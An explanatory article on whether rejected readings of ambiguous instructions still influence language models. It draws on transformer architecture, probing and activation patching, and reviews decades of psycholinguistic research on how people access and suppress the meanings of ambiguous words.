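# Do rejected readings of ambiguous instructions still steer language models?

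## What would it mean for a rejected reading to steer a model?

Many instructions can be interpreted in more than one way, but a large language model, a program that writes text by predicting it one small piece at a time, usually acts on only one interpretation. That interpretation is the selected reading. Any other interpretation the instruction allows is a rejected reading, and whether rejected readings still affect what the model does is an open question. Suppose a company types, "Suggest ten names for our new crane. We make harbour machinery." A crane can be a bird or a lifting machine, but the second sentence makes clear that this one is a machine, and the model suggests names for a machine. Suppose someone then sends this request a few thousand times, sends the same number of requests with "hoist" in place of "crane", and finds that bird-like names such as Heron and Longshanks appear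 more often in the crane lists. The bird reading would then have had some influence on the answers, even though every list was for a machine.

Misreading an ambiguous instruction can do more harm when an assistant has access to someone's files. Suppose a user tells it, "Delete the drafts and notes from March." The words "from March" may describe only the notes, in which case the assistant should delete every draft, plus the March notes. If they describe the drafts as well, it should delete only the drafts and notes from March. If the assistant chooses this second, more cautious reading, it will leave the April drafts in place. The rejected reading would still steer it if, later in the same task, it treated those drafts as files the user had wanted to delete.

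Here, steering means that the model acts on one reading and the rejected reading still has an effect. Choosing the wrong reading in the first place is a different problem, which certainly happens. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes agents that follow different reasonable strategies from run to run because the instruction allows several, and reports better results over repeated runs when the instruction specifies what counts as success.

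### Kinds of ambiguity

"Crane" is ambiguous because the word has several meanings. Some such words have unrelated meanings, like "bat" (the animal or the sports equipment). Others have related meanings, which linguists call polysemy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Ambiguity* (2011) gives "in" as a standard case of polysemy ("in a car", "in trouble") and adds that many linguists see no principled border between the two groups. Regneri, Scheller and Laue (2026), in *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts*, put "crane" among the words with related meanings, which is reasonable because the machine was named after the bird. This relation makes "crane" a slightly awkward example, since a marketing department that knows it is selling a machine might still call it Heron as a joke. A bird-like name therefore doesn't prove that the bird reading of the instruction influenced the model.

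No word in the deletion request is ambiguous, but the words can be grouped in more than one way, which linguists call structural ambiguity. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, give a database request with the same structure, "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", which translates into two queries that differ only in their brackets. In ambiguity of reference, the words and their grouping are clear, but a phrase could refer to more than one thing. In another of their examples, a user reads a passage about the rulers of Silesia, asks about Bohemia, and then asks "What other state ruled it?" The user could mean the state that ruled before Bohemia, the one that ruled after it, or the one that ruled in the 14th century, and each reading has its own answer.

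Many instructions lack detail without being ambiguous. "Suggest ten names" has one meaning, though it leaves open how long the names should be. The encyclopedia's example is a speaker with three sisters who announces a visit to "one of my sisters". The listener cannot tell which sister, but the sentence is not ambiguous. The distinction matters because a missing detail is not a rejected reading.

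The distinction between ambiguous and general terms may also correspond to something inside the models. Regneri and colleagues trained small models from scratch on recipes and children's stories after merging pairs of words in the texts. They merged the unrelated words "marmalade" and "structure" into "structalade" to create an ambiguous word, and "mango" and "papaya" into "papango" to create a general term. In the models' internal representations, the ambiguous words took on a particular meaning from their context, while the general terms stayed general. These models are tiny, so the result is only suggestive. AI researchers also often call both ambiguous and general instructions "ambiguous", which makes their findings harder to compare.

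"Harbour machinery" rules out the bird in one invented request, but nothing in the deletion request rules out either grouping, so a model that acts on the deletion request without asking is guessing. Such guesses can favour one reading. *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026) drew 50 translations of each ambiguous sentence from each model. In its examples, most models leaned strongly towards a single reading after instruction tuning, the extra training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

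### How a transformer processes the request

Word order matters a good deal to how a model interprets "crane" because of the model's architecture. Nearly all current language models are transformers. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes how they work for readers without a technical background. The model first splits the text into tokens, which may be words or fragments of words (Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model, needs four tokens for "Colosseum"). It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers then updates step by step. The running vector at one token's position is called the residual stream, and its value at a given layer is a state. At the end, the model converts the last token's state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it to the text and runs again.

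Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, emphasise that each layer adds its result to the residual stream and does not overwrite what was there. A layer has two parts. One, a small neural network, works on each position separately. The other, attention, moves information between positions, which is how the states at "crane" can pick up anything from the word "names". Attention obeys a causal rule: a position can draw on itself and on earlier positions, never on later ones. With the details left out, the state of token $i$ after one more layer is

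$$h_i^{\ell+1} = h_i^{\ell} + f_\ell(h_1^{\ell}, \dots, h_i^{\ell})$$

where $\ell$ counts the layers and $f_\ell$ stands for everything that the next layer does. No token after $i$ appears on the right-hand side.

Suppose each word and full stop in the crane request is one token, so "crane" is token 7 and "harbour" is token 11. The model computes its states for "crane" only from "Suggest ten names for our new crane" and never revises them. They would have been the same if the company had gone on to write "We run a bird sanctuary". Only the states at later positions can reflect that this crane is a machine. If the company reverses the order of the sentences, "harbour machinery" comes first, and the states at "crane" can reflect it.

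Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, measured how much such an order effect can lower accuracy on multiple-choice questions about a passage of text. Across 21 models of up to 9 billion parameters, accuracy was 69% when the passage came before the question and its answer options, and 55% when it came last. In the second order, the model computes its states for the options before it has processed the passage. Models whose attention runs in both directions showed practically no gap. Repeating the options after the passage, so that the second copy could draw on it, recovered about 8 points, and letting the models reason in writing before answering roughly halved the gap. Repetition seems to help more widely. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports that sending the whole prompt twice improved results in 47 of 70 tests and worsened none. The crane request also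 leaves a model with states that it computed before the decisive information arrived, although answer options are not ambiguous words.

The published experiment closest to the question about instructions starts from this fact. Ding (2026), in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, studied garden-path sentences, whose beginning invites an analysis that a later word rules out. In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", a model has already processed "the deer" as the thing the man hunted by the time "ran" arrives. Ding points out that the architecture alone does not determine whether later text draws on the states computed before "ran" or on newer ones that reflect the correction. The causal rule makes it possible for a rejected reading to survive, but experiments are needed to show whether it has any effect.

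The deletion request does not fit this pattern because neither grouping can form before the model reaches the last two words, "from March". The rejected grouping therefore has no early advantage, and findings about words or sentences that a later word clarifies may not apply to it.

Applying all this to the best-known commercial systems requires some inference. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) names the transformer with a causal rule as the standard design behind GPT, Gemini and Claude, but notes that OpenAI has not disclosed the architecture of GPT-4 and GPT-5.

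### Probes and patching

Researchers often find out what a state contains by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property from the state. A probe for the crane request might learn to tell bird contexts from machine contexts by the states at the word "crane". If it succeeds, the states contain that information, but the model may not use it. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) took a probe that detects whether a model treats a statement as true, and broke the states down into many separate features. Removing features that mattered both to the probe and to the model's own true-or-false answer flipped that answer on up to 27% of statements. Removing equally many features that mattered mainly to the probe flipped 6%, compared with 1% for features picked at random.

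Activation patching directly tests whether a model uses the information in its states. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) defines it as overwriting some states during one run of the model with states saved from a run on a different input, then observing how the output changes. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, a model that reads "The Colosseum is in the city of" predicts "Rome". When they replace one of its states with the matching state from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, it predicts "Paris", so that state was enough to change the prediction. Ok and Lee applied activation patching to their multiple-choice questions. They kept the passage at the end but replaced the states for the answer options with those from a run where the passage came first, and accuracy rose by 6 points.

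A patch that changes nothing is harder to interpret. Researchers usually patch one place at a time, and *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) shows that this can miss effects that two places produce together. In 171 of 185 runs on three small models, such an interaction was more than ten times as visible when the experimenters patched both places at once. If the bird reading of the crane request were spread over several words, replacing the states of just one might not change the output.

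### Four separate claims

The statement that a rejected reading "steers" a model bundles together several claims, each of which needs its own kind of evidence:

1. The rejected reading is present in the model's states.
2. Later computation reads it from there.
3. It changes the output.
4. The model does not disclose this.

A reading can be present in a model without steering its answer. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) looked at trials in which a model had given the wrong one of several competing values, and found that a probe could still recover the right value from the final layer 74% of the time, 37 times the rate of chance. Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, found that features for both readings of an unfinished garden-path sentence were active at the same time, but the models did not reuse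 those features to answer questions about the sentence. The reverse also happens. In models that count objects in images, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports states that changed the answer when the experimenters patched them, although probes recovered little about the count. So the bird reading may still influence a model's answer even if a probe doesn't find it.

A model may use the bird reading without any noticeable change in its output. Two later layers may draw on the reading and cancel each other out. Or the reading may double the chance of "Heron" from one in ten thousand to two in ten thousand, which nobody would notice in a list of ten names. Whether the output has changed also depends on what it is compared with. The ideal comparison is the same request to the same model without the bird reading, but no prompt can produce exactly that. A request that says "hoist"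 is only an approximation.

A model can fail to disclose that an alternative reading exists, or that the alternative influenced what it did. Saparina and Lapata observe that language models often commit to one interpretation without acknowledging that there are others. A model could also mention both groupings of the deletion request, state which one it chose, and still act partly on the other without disclosing it. This would not have to be concealment, since a model may have no means of detecting the influence.

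### Rejected does not mean suppressed

A reading is "rejected" if the model acted on a different one. This doesn't imply that the model considered the bird and then suppressed the idea. Suppression is a stronger claim because it requires some process that actively lowers a reading's activation, and a sensible list of machine names is not evidence of such a process.

A reading that seems rejected may never have been available to the model. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) argues that ambiguity depends on the model as well as the text, because a question can have several correct answers while a given model can produce only one of them. A small model might connect "crane" only with building sites, in which case it has no bird reading to suppress.

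Where the bird reading does form, a transformer has no obvious way to let it fade at that position. According to Elhage and colleagues, information in the residual stream persists unless a later layer actively deletes it. They saw hints of such deletion in components that seem to read a piece of information and write its negative back. Under the causal rule, though, a layer working at the position of "crane" has no access to the harbour, so it cannot use the harbour as grounds for deleting the bird. The model can respond only at later positions, by drawing less on "crane" or by adding something that counteracts what it drew. It may also do neither, and the machine reading may just outweigh the bird.

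Psycholinguists have faced the same puzzle with human listeners since the 1970s. They first had to find out whether the unwanted meaning of a word becomes active at all.

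## Do people activate every meaning of an ambiguous word?

Listeners can report only the meanings they noticed, so asking them which ones came to mind is not much help. Someone who hears "The doctor asked her to step onto the scale" thinks of weighing and will sincerely deny having thought of fish scales. Onifer and Swinney (1981), in *Accessing lexical ambiguities during sentence comprehension*, point out that people are usually aware only of the end result of processing an ambiguous word, and that tasks done after the sentence ends mostly reflect that result too. Psycholinguists therefore needed a measurement that they could take within a fraction of a second of the word and that didn't depend on what the listener noticed.

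### Lexical decision and cross-modal priming

In a lexical decision task, participants see a string of letters on a screen and press one button if it is a word and another if it is not. They usually take between half a second and a second, but respond faster when they have just encountered something related. For example, they recognize "nurse" as a word sooner after "doctor" than after "butter". This is an example of priming, in which something a person has just processed affects how they understand or produce a later item.

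Cross-modal priming combines lexical decision with listening. Swinney, Onifer and colleagues (1979), in *Semantic facilitation across sensory modalities in the processing of individual words*, found that hearing a word speeds up decisions about related written words. A test of an ambiguous word then goes like this:

1. The participant listens to a sentence through headphones and tries to understand it.
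2. At a moment the researchers have chosen, such as the end of the ambiguous word, letters appear on a screen while the sentence carries on.
3. The participant decides whether the letters form a word.
4. The researchers compare reaction times for words related to each meaning with reaction times for unrelated control words.

The amount of priming is the reaction time for the control word minus the reaction time for the related word. If it is reliably above zero, the researchers infer that the related meaning was active at that moment.

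The participant never has to judge the ambiguous word and may not realise that it is ambiguous. The participant would also gain little by looking for connections between the sentences and the written words. In Onifer and Swinney's first experiment, a written word related to the meaning that fitted the sentence appeared in only 4 of 56 trials.

The best-known use of the method is Swinney's 1979 study of words with two roughly equally common meanings. In one passage, a man finds "several spiders, roaches and other bugs" in the corner of a room in a government building. A second version leaves out the spiders and roaches, so the bugs could also be hidden microphones. As the word "bugs" ended, participants saw ANT, which is related to insects, SPY, which is related to microphones, or SEW, which is related to neither. They responded faster to both ANT and SPY than to SEW, even in the version with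 spiders and roaches, where the bugs were clearly insects.

When Swinney presented the written words four syllables later, only words related to the meaning that fit the context still showed priming. *The time course of contextual influences during lexical ambiguity resolution* (Sheridan and Reingold, 2012) gives this delay as 200 milliseconds, but four syllables of ordinary speech take most of a second. Swinney concluded that listeners briefly access every meaning of a word regardless of context, then use the context to choose one.

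Tanenhaus, Leiman and Seidenberg reached a similar conclusion in the same year with words that can be a noun or a verb. *Chronometric Studies of Lexical Ambiguity Resolution* (Seidenberg and Tanenhaus, 1980) describes the experiment. Participants heard "John began to tire" or "John bought the tire" and then read a word aloud from a screen. Immediately after either sentence, they read both SLEEP and WHEEL faster than after a control sentence such as "John began to leave". After 200 milliseconds, they were faster only for the word that fitted the sentence. The wheel meaning therefore became active even though the grammar of "began to tire" rules it out.

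### Four accounts of access

These results support the exhaustive access account, which holds that a word's form activates all its meanings and context has an effect only afterwards. The opposing selective access account holds that a suitable context allows only the fitting meaning to become active.

Hogaboam and Perfetti had proposed a third possibility, ordered access, in 1975. On this account, people check the most frequent meaning first and go on to a less frequent one only if the first doesn't fit. This could explain priming for both meanings of "bugs", because when two meanings are equally common, some people may start with the insects and others with the microphones. People who start with the meaning that fits would access only that one, but the group average would show some priming for both.

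In 1988, Duffy, Morris and Rayner proposed a compromise called reordered access, in which all meanings become active, but not at the same time. Frequent meanings and those supported by the preceding context become active sooner. If two meanings become active at about the same time, they compete and the reader slows down.

The accounts are easiest to tell apart with words that have a dominant (more frequent) and a subordinate (less frequent) meaning. They predict the following at the moment the word ends:

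| Account | Context supports the dominant meaning | Context supports the subordinate meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive access | Both active | Both active |
| Selective access | Only dominant active | Only subordinate active |
| Ordered access | Only dominant active | Both active |
| Reordered access | Both active, dominant well ahead | Both active at about the same time |

Onifer and Swinney designed their experiments to separate exhaustive from ordered access, so the important case was a sentence that supported the dominant meaning. In their first experiment, 40 students heard 16 ambiguous words in sentences. In a separate test, 89% of people on average had named the dominant meaning of these words first. When the sentence supported the dominant meaning, participants responded to words related to the subordinate meaning in 734 milliseconds, compared with 833 for control words, whereas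 ordered access predicts no difference.

The second experiment used 48 new words and 64 students, and added a test 1.5 seconds after the ambiguous word. It produced these amounts of priming, in milliseconds:

| Meaning the sentence supports | Meaning the written word is related to | Immediately | After 1.5 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant | Dominant | 34 | 29 |
| Dominant | Subordinate | 34 | −3 |
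| Subordinate | Dominant | 25 | −1 |
| Subordinate | Subordinate | 72 | 52 |

The individual numbers are less certain than the pattern. The 25-millisecond priming effect for an unwanted dominant meaning is significant at the 5% level only on a one-sided test ($t = 1.89$ with 48 degrees of freedom). The control words were also imperfectly matched. Onifer and Swinney accepted pairs that differed by up to 50 milliseconds when people saw them without a sentence, as long as the difference was not statistically significant. But poor matching can't easily explain the immediate effect, because it would also have produced a spurious effect in the delayed test, which used the same pairs and found no priming for the unwanted meaning.

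### Strongly constraining contexts

Other experiments, including some that Seidenberg and Tanenhaus themselves report, found no sign of the unwanted meaning even immediately after the ambiguous word. After "The farmer removed the straw", participants read the word related to hay faster, but not the word related to the other meaning, both immediately and after 200 milliseconds. The researchers suggested that "farmer" had raised the activation of the hay meaning before participants reached "straw". But when they tried similar contexts with words that can be a noun or a verb, as in "The nearsighted timekeeper dropped his watch", both meanings became active. This surprised them, so they repeated the experiment and got the same result.

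The straw result is hard to reconcile with "bugs". Spiders and roaches are at least as closely related to insects as farmers are to hay, yet Swinney found priming for SPY. The difference might come from the task. Someone who has just heard "bugs" could connect it with SPY only on seeing SPY, and a connection is a good clue that the letters form a word. That clue helps with a lexical decision but much less with reading a word aloud. If this happens often, lexical decision overstates how many meanings the sentence itself activated. But it would not explain "tire", because that experiment used reading aloud and still showed priming for both meanings.

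Tabossi, Colombo and Job (1987), in *Accessing Lexical Ambiguity*, used Swinney's method and argued that earlier contexts had been too weak. They wrote sentences that emphasized the most characteristic features of one meaning. For example, "safe" showed priming after a sentence about a violent hurricane that did not damage the ships in the port, because safety is a feature of ports and not of port wine. When such a context supported the dominant meaning, only words related to that meaning showed priming. When it supported the subordinate meaning, both the context and the frequency of the meaning had an effect.

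Tabossi and colleagues took this as evidence for selective access, but the pattern is only partly selective. A strong context seems to have kept a rare meaning from becoming active but not to have removed a common meaning's advantage. Ordered access predicts much the same pattern, and reordered access can explain it if the rare meaning was active too weakly or too late for the test to detect.

In *Sources of Sentence Constraint on Lexical Ambiguity Resolution*, Vu, Kellas and Paul concluded that a sentence can strongly and immediately constrain the meaning of an ambiguous word if it contains sufficiently specific words in the right places. They got the same results when the written word appeared 80 milliseconds after the ambiguous word began. The results no longer held when they kept the helpful words but changed the sentence's overall meaning. This suggests that the constraint came from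 what the sentence meant and not just from associations between single words.

All of these arguments for selective access depend on finding no priming. Onifer and Swinney found priming for unwanted meanings, but the effects were mostly around 30 milliseconds, in reaction times of about 700 milliseconds. An experiment could easily miss an effect half that size, so finding no priming is weaker evidence for selective access than it sounds.

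### Eye movements and the subordinate bias effect

Duffy, Morris and Rayner recorded how long readers looked at ambiguous words, without using written test words. They compared these times with those for unambiguous words of similar length and frequency in the same sentences. Some of the ambiguous words were balanced, with two equally common meanings, and others were biased, with one dominant meaning. The text before the word either supported one meaning or was neutral.

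According to Sheridan and Reingold, readers slowed down on balanced words, whose two meanings are equally common, after neutral text but not after text that made the meaning clear. With biased words, which have one dominant meaning, readers slowed down when the preceding text supported the less common, subordinate meaning, but not after neutral text. This delay is called the subordinate bias effect. Under the reordered access account, both delays occur because two meanings become available at the same time. This happens with balanced words when the context favours neither meaning, and with biased words when the context speeds up access to the subordinate meaning.

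Sheridan and Reingold measured the effect in 60 readers. Each of their 60 ambiguous words appeared once in a sentence supporting its dominant meaning ("I went to the dry cleaners to pick up the suit") and once in a sentence supporting its subordinate meaning ("The law firm agreed to represent me in the suit"). Readers initially looked at the word for an average of 259 milliseconds in the subordinate sentences and 241 in the dominant ones. With later returns to the word included, the averages were 371 and 316 milliseconds. People who guessed the next word from the preceding text produced the ambiguous word about equally often in both kinds of sentence (14% and 16%), so predictability probably doesn't explain the difference.

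Context also had an early effect. Sheridan and Reingold calculated the share of first looks at the word that lasted longer than each duration, in steps of one millisecond. This share began to differ reliably between the two types of sentence at 139 milliseconds, and only about 8% of first looks were shorter than that. If context affected reading only after people had accessed every meaning, it should mainly lengthen the long looks.

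The subordinate bias effect does not by itself show that the dominant meaning was active. A rare meaning might take longer to retrieve, as rare words do, without any competition from the common one. The choice of control word, against which reading times are compared, also matters a lot. Kaltsa and Papadopoulou (2024), in *The Processing of Lexical Ambiguity*, note that the effect appears when the control word is as frequent as all meanings of the ambiguous word combined, and when the subordinate meaning is very rare, coming to mind only about 10% of the time. A control word as rare as the subordinate meaning is itself slow to read, which would leave less of a delay to explain. Supporters of selective access also argue that the contexts were not strong enough.

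Another rival is the integration model, which Rayner and Frazier proposed in 1989. In this model, all meanings become active in order of frequency, and context only helps the reader fit a meaning into the sentence. The delay occurs because the dominant meaning does not fit and the reader has to wait for the next one. Dopkins, Morris and Rayner tested this in 1992 with sentences such as "Inaudible as a result of the static, the speaker was completely rewired". The opening suggests a loudspeaker but does not rule out a person. If the integration model is right, readers should settle on the person, the more common meaning, because it fits well enough so far, and then slow down at "rewired". Instead, they spent longer on "speaker" and less time on the later words than after a neutral opening. Apparently, the context had activated the rarer meaning early enough for readers to choose the loudspeaker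 straight away.

### Brain potentials and the state of the dispute

Reaction times capture only the end of a process, while electrodes on the scalp can track it as it unfolds. Researchers look especially at the N400, a dip in voltage about 400 milliseconds after a word appears. Kousaie, Laliberté and colleagues (2015), in *A Behavioral and Electrophysiological Investigation of the Effect of Bilingualism*, explain that the dip is smaller for words a person expects or has been primed for. In one earlier study they summarise, Van Petten and Kutas showed a test word 200 milliseconds after the ambiguous word. The unwanted meaning had an effect, but it began later than the effect of the fitting meaning. When the delay was 700 milliseconds, only the fitting meaning had an effect. In another study they summarise, Swaab and colleagues found that both meanings were partly active at first, and that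 the dominant meaning was always partly active, whichever meaning the sentence supported.

The delay in Van Petten and Kutas's result is consistent with reordered access. It is also consistent with the possibility that the test word itself sometimes revives an unwanted meaning, since that could begin only after the person had read the word.

Sereno, Brewer and O'Donnell (2003), in *Context Effects in Word Recognition*, looked for effects of context much earlier, between 132 and 192 milliseconds after the word appeared. Sheridan and Reingold count the results as support for an early influence, and the timing agrees well with their own 139 milliseconds. Part of the evidence is weak, because context had only a marginal effect on rare unambiguous words. *Words in context*, a review of such studies, argues more generally against a first stage of word processing that is unaffected by context, because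 the effects of words and context follow a similar time course.

People also differ in how they process ambiguous words. Kousaie and colleagues compared 21 monolinguals with 17 bilinguals. The two groups' answers did not differ, but their brain responses suggested that the monolinguals relied more on context to reach the right meaning, while the bilinguals had both meanings active. Although the groups were small, the result suggests that the same behaviour can come from different underlying processes.

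Sheridan and Reingold cite Lucas's 1999 meta-analysis of context effects as a reason to doubt that the early priming experiments showed context taking effect late. Kaltsa and Papadopoulou describe a more recent study by Andreou and colleagues that found selective access in a very small sample. The 14 Greek adults showed priming for both meanings after neutral sentences, but after sentences that supported one meaning, they showed priming only for that meaning, even with no delay. *Processing Homophones Interactively* (2018) states that decades of research have not produced a definitive answer.

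The strict version of exhaustive access, in which context has no influence at first, now looks hard to defend. Reordered access explains more of the findings than its rivals do. Researchers still don't know whether a strong enough context can keep an unwanted meaning from becoming active at all, particularly when that meaning is the dominant one. Sheridan and Reingold say their results do not decide this.

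### When the context comes after the word

In all the disputed cases, the helpful context came before the ambiguous word. In the crane request, "We make harbour machinery" comes after the word it clarifies. People seem to guess when the context comes later. Seidenberg and Tanenhaus played neutral sentences such as "John removed the organ" and found priming for both meanings immediately. After 200 milliseconds, priming was almost exactly halfway between the levels they would expect with both meanings active and with neither active. They inferred that each listener had kept only one meaning, even though clarification might still have followed.

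In *Do resource constraints affect lexical processing?*, Leinenger, Myslín and colleagues (2017) recorded readers' eye movements on sentences that clarified an ambiguous word either soon after it or several words later. Readers had more trouble when the clarification supported the word's less common meaning, but the length of the delay made no difference. This counts against the idea that readers hold on to both meanings and gradually lose the rarer one as memory runs short. The remaining possibilities are that readers commit to the dominant meaning at once, or that they keep both with little effort, each weighted by its probability.

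The second possibility has a simple mathematical form. The surprisal of a word $w$ after a context $c$ is $-\ln P(w \mid c)$, and a reader who keeps several meanings $m$ in play gets that probability by adding them up:

$$P(w \mid c) = \sum_m P(m \mid c)\,P(w \mid m, c)$$

If the clarifying word makes sense under only one meaning, the sum has one term, and the surprisal is $-\ln P(m \mid c) - \ln P(w \mid m, c)$. Leinenger and colleagues mention an earlier experiment with words such as "boxer", whose dominant and subordinate meanings had a frequency ratio of 7.8 to 2.2. If each clarifying word is equally likely given its own meaning, the word that fits the rarer meaning has a surprisal $\ln(7.8/2.2)$, or about 1.3 nats, higher. A nat is a unit of log-probability, and a difference of 1 nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The formula does not include the neutral words between the ambiguous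 word and the clarifying one, so a longer delay should not matter.

### Predictions for language models

Research on people suggests that a rejected meaning is most likely to have an effect when it is the dominant one. For a language model, the dominant meaning is presumably the one that appears most often in its training text. An experiment with "crane" should therefore include requests where the bird is the wrong meaning and requests where the machine is, because the results may be quite different. Recent experience can also shift people's preferences. *Retuning of Lexical-Semantic Representations* reports that after people met a word once in its rarer sense, their preference for that sense rose from 25% to 29% half an hour later. An earlier mention of birds in the same conversation might likewise make the bird meaning more available to a model.

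A stronger context should leave less of the rejected meaning active, but a strong context doesn't necessarily rule that meaning out. Listeners who heard "The farmer removed the straw" activated only the hay meaning, even though the sentence could refer to a drinking straw. "John began to tire" can't refer to a wheel, yet listeners still activated that meaning. So a user could write an instruction that nobody would misunderstand and still leave the other meaning active. Experimenters should vary separately how far a context rules out the wrong meaning and how closely its words relate to the right one.

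Finally, a rejected meaning should have more effect when the clarification comes after the ambiguous word. If the company writes "We make harbour machinery. Suggest ten names for our new crane", selective access predicts that the bird meaning may never become active, while exhaustive access predicts that it will, at least briefly. If the sentence about machinery comes second, every account allows the bird meaning to become active at "crane", and later words don't change a transformer's states at that word. Transformers have no direct equivalent of milliseconds, though their successive layers are a rough counterpart.

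These predictions apply less well to the two groupings of the deletion request, because they concern words whose meanings people already know and have encountered with varying frequency. The participants also only had to understand sentences, and none of these experiments tested whether an unwanted meaning affected what a person did next.

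## What happens in people to the meaning they reject?

About a second after hearing "bugs", Swinney's listeners no longer responded faster to SPY than to an unrelated word. The reaction times don't show how the hidden-microphone meaning lost its effect. It may have faded by itself, weakened because of competition from the insect meaning, or been suppressed by some other process. These explanations predict different things about what the person does next.

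### Decay, competition and suppression

On the decay account, a meaning that receives no further support fades. A simple version gives its activation at time $t$ after the word as

$$a(t) = b + (a_0 - b)\,e^{-t/\tau}$$

where $a_0$ is the activation right after the word, $\tau$ sets the speed of fading, and $b$ is the baseline, the activation the meaning has when nothing has recently called it up. The curve approaches $b$ but never drops below it. Once decay has finished, the unwanted meaning is exactly as available as if the word had never occurred.

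Gernsbacher (1991), in *Language Comprehension as Structure Building*, argues that context actively suppresses the meaning a reader rejects. When someone reads "He dug in the garden with the spade", the representation of the digging and the garden sends signals that dampen the playing-card meaning. A separate process, enhancement, raises the activation of whatever the reader needs. Gernsbacher rejects both decay and the competition account, which the book calls mutual inhibition. On that account, the meanings inhibit each other, so one becomes less active because the other becomes more active.

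Gernsbacher argues against the see-saw account, in which the unwanted meaning loses activation simply because the fitting one gains it. The argument is strong against a strict see-saw but weaker against looser forms of competition, because a fitting meaning that is already close to its maximum can suppress the other without rising much further.

### The spade and the ace

The best-known evidence for suppression comes from experiments that Gernsbacher ran with Faust and other colleagues around 1990. Participants read a sentence such as "He dug with the spade", then saw the word ACE and decided whether it was related to what the sentence meant. The correct answer was no. In control trials, the sentence ended with "shovel" instead. If the playing-card meaning of "spade" is active, ACE seems relevant for a moment and takes longer to reject, so the measure is

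$$\text{interference} = RT(\text{ACE after "spade"}) - RT(\text{ACE after "shovel"})$$

In Swinney's task an active meaning made people faster, whereas here it makes them slower.

The researchers tested people with good and poor comprehension skill, either immediately after the sentence or about a second later. According to the summary in *Comprehension Skill* (McNamara, 1997), the card meaning interfered equally strongly in both groups in the immediate test. About a second later, the skilled group showed no interference, but the less skilled group was still slow to reject ACE.

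The difference extended beyond words with two meanings. Gernsbacher reports that less skilled comprehenders also had more trouble getting rid of "rose" after reading "rows", and of objects typical of a scene but missing from it. Tal and Bar describe one of these experiments in *The proactive brain and the fate of dead hypotheses* (2014). Participants saw a group of farm objects for a quarter of a second, then said whether a named object had been among them. They took longer to reject "tractor" than "kettle". A second later, only the less skilled comprehenders were still slower to reject "tractor".

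Gernsbacher found that less skilled readers activated information that fit the context more strongly than skilled readers did. She therefore attributes their difficulty to poor suppression rather than poor use of context.

For less skilled readers, then, a rejected meaning can still interfere with a decision a second later. But ACE, like SPY, may itself bring the rejected meaning back to mind. These results also concern how long people took to answer "no", and don't show that the card meaning changed anyone's answer. A changed answer would be closer to a model putting Heron on a list of machine names.

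### Below the baseline

According to Tal and Bar, Nievas and Marí-Beffa found that people took longer to access the incorrect meaning of an ambiguous word than to access neutral meanings that nothing had activated. Ordinary decay can't explain why a rejected meaning would become harder to access than one that was never active.

People respond more slowly to something they have recently ignored. This is called negative priming, and many psychologists attribute it to memory rather than suppression. On that view, seeing the item again brings back the memory of having to ignore it, which slows the response. The items in Nievas and Marí-Beffa's experiment did not repeat, which makes the memory explanation less likely. However, the effect appeared mostly when participants had to put accuracy before speed. People may suppress an unwanted meaning only when it could cause a serious mistake.

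A meaning can also fall below its baseline when no context has ruled it out. In *Word Meaning Frequencies Affect Negative Compatibility Effects In Masked Priming*, Brocher and Koenig (2016) showed people words such as "bank" for 50 milliseconds and immediately covered them with a row of symbols. When the symbols stayed for 250 milliseconds, participants were slower than baseline to recognise "rob", which relates to the dominant meaning of "bank", but not "swim", which relates to the subordinate one. They were faster than baseline when tested earlier.

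The baseline in this experiment replaced "bank" with a meaningless string of letters. A real word might have made participants prepare to press the "word" button and then hold back, which would slow their next press of the same button. But that should have slowed "swim" as well as "rob". So the word's meaning seems to matter, even though participants had no sentence that could have made them choose the river meaning over the money meaning.

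In an experiment by Johnson and Anderson, suppression seems to have changed which words people produced. *Suppression of non-selected solutions as a possible brain mechanism for ambiguity resolution* (Kireev, Korotkov and colleagues, 2022) describes how participants practised the verb meaning of "prune" by completing "prune t_ _m" as "trim" several times. Afterwards, they were less likely to complete "yogurt f_ _" with "fruit", a word related to the noun. The second cue doesn't mention prunes, so the result is hard to explain by a stronger link between "prune" and gardening, and the practice seems to have affected the fruit meaning itself.

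A rejected meaning could therefore steer later behaviour by making related words less likely. If this happened in a language model, the model would produce bird-like names less often after "crane" than after "hoist", and an experimenter who looked only for an increase would miss the effect.

Kireev and colleagues looked for suppression by scanning the brains of 48 Russian speakers as they completed pairs of words with missing letters. After an adjective meaning "dry", for example, the fragment "-ino" should become *vino* (wine), though the letters also allow *kino* (cinema). When a fragment had a second solution, the signal was weaker in several regions related to language, which the researchers interpret as suppression of the solution not chosen. This evidence is indirect, because a weaker signal could have other causes. The fragments also differ from ambiguous words, since the two solutions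 are separate words with different spellings. Kireev and colleagues ran the study to help settle whether people actively suppress the alternatives they don't choose, a question they describe as still unresolved.

### Can knowledge replace suppression?

McNamara argues that skilled readers think of more relevant ideas and don't suppress anything. Someone who reads about a man digging with a spade may think of gardens, dirt and planting, which all support the garden tool meaning of "spade" and not the playing card meaning.

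To show that this could work, McNamara simulated the spade experiment with a network of connected concepts. Activation spreads along the connections and gathers on concepts with many active neighbours, while isolated concepts lose it. McNamara built three versions, which differed only in how much knowledge about digging they contained:

| Simulated reader | Activation of garden tool | Activation of playing card | Steps to decide about ACE |
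|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 0.987 | 0.198 | 16 |
| Medium | 1.000 | 0.268 | 26 |
| Less skilled | 0.974 | 0.491 | 70 |

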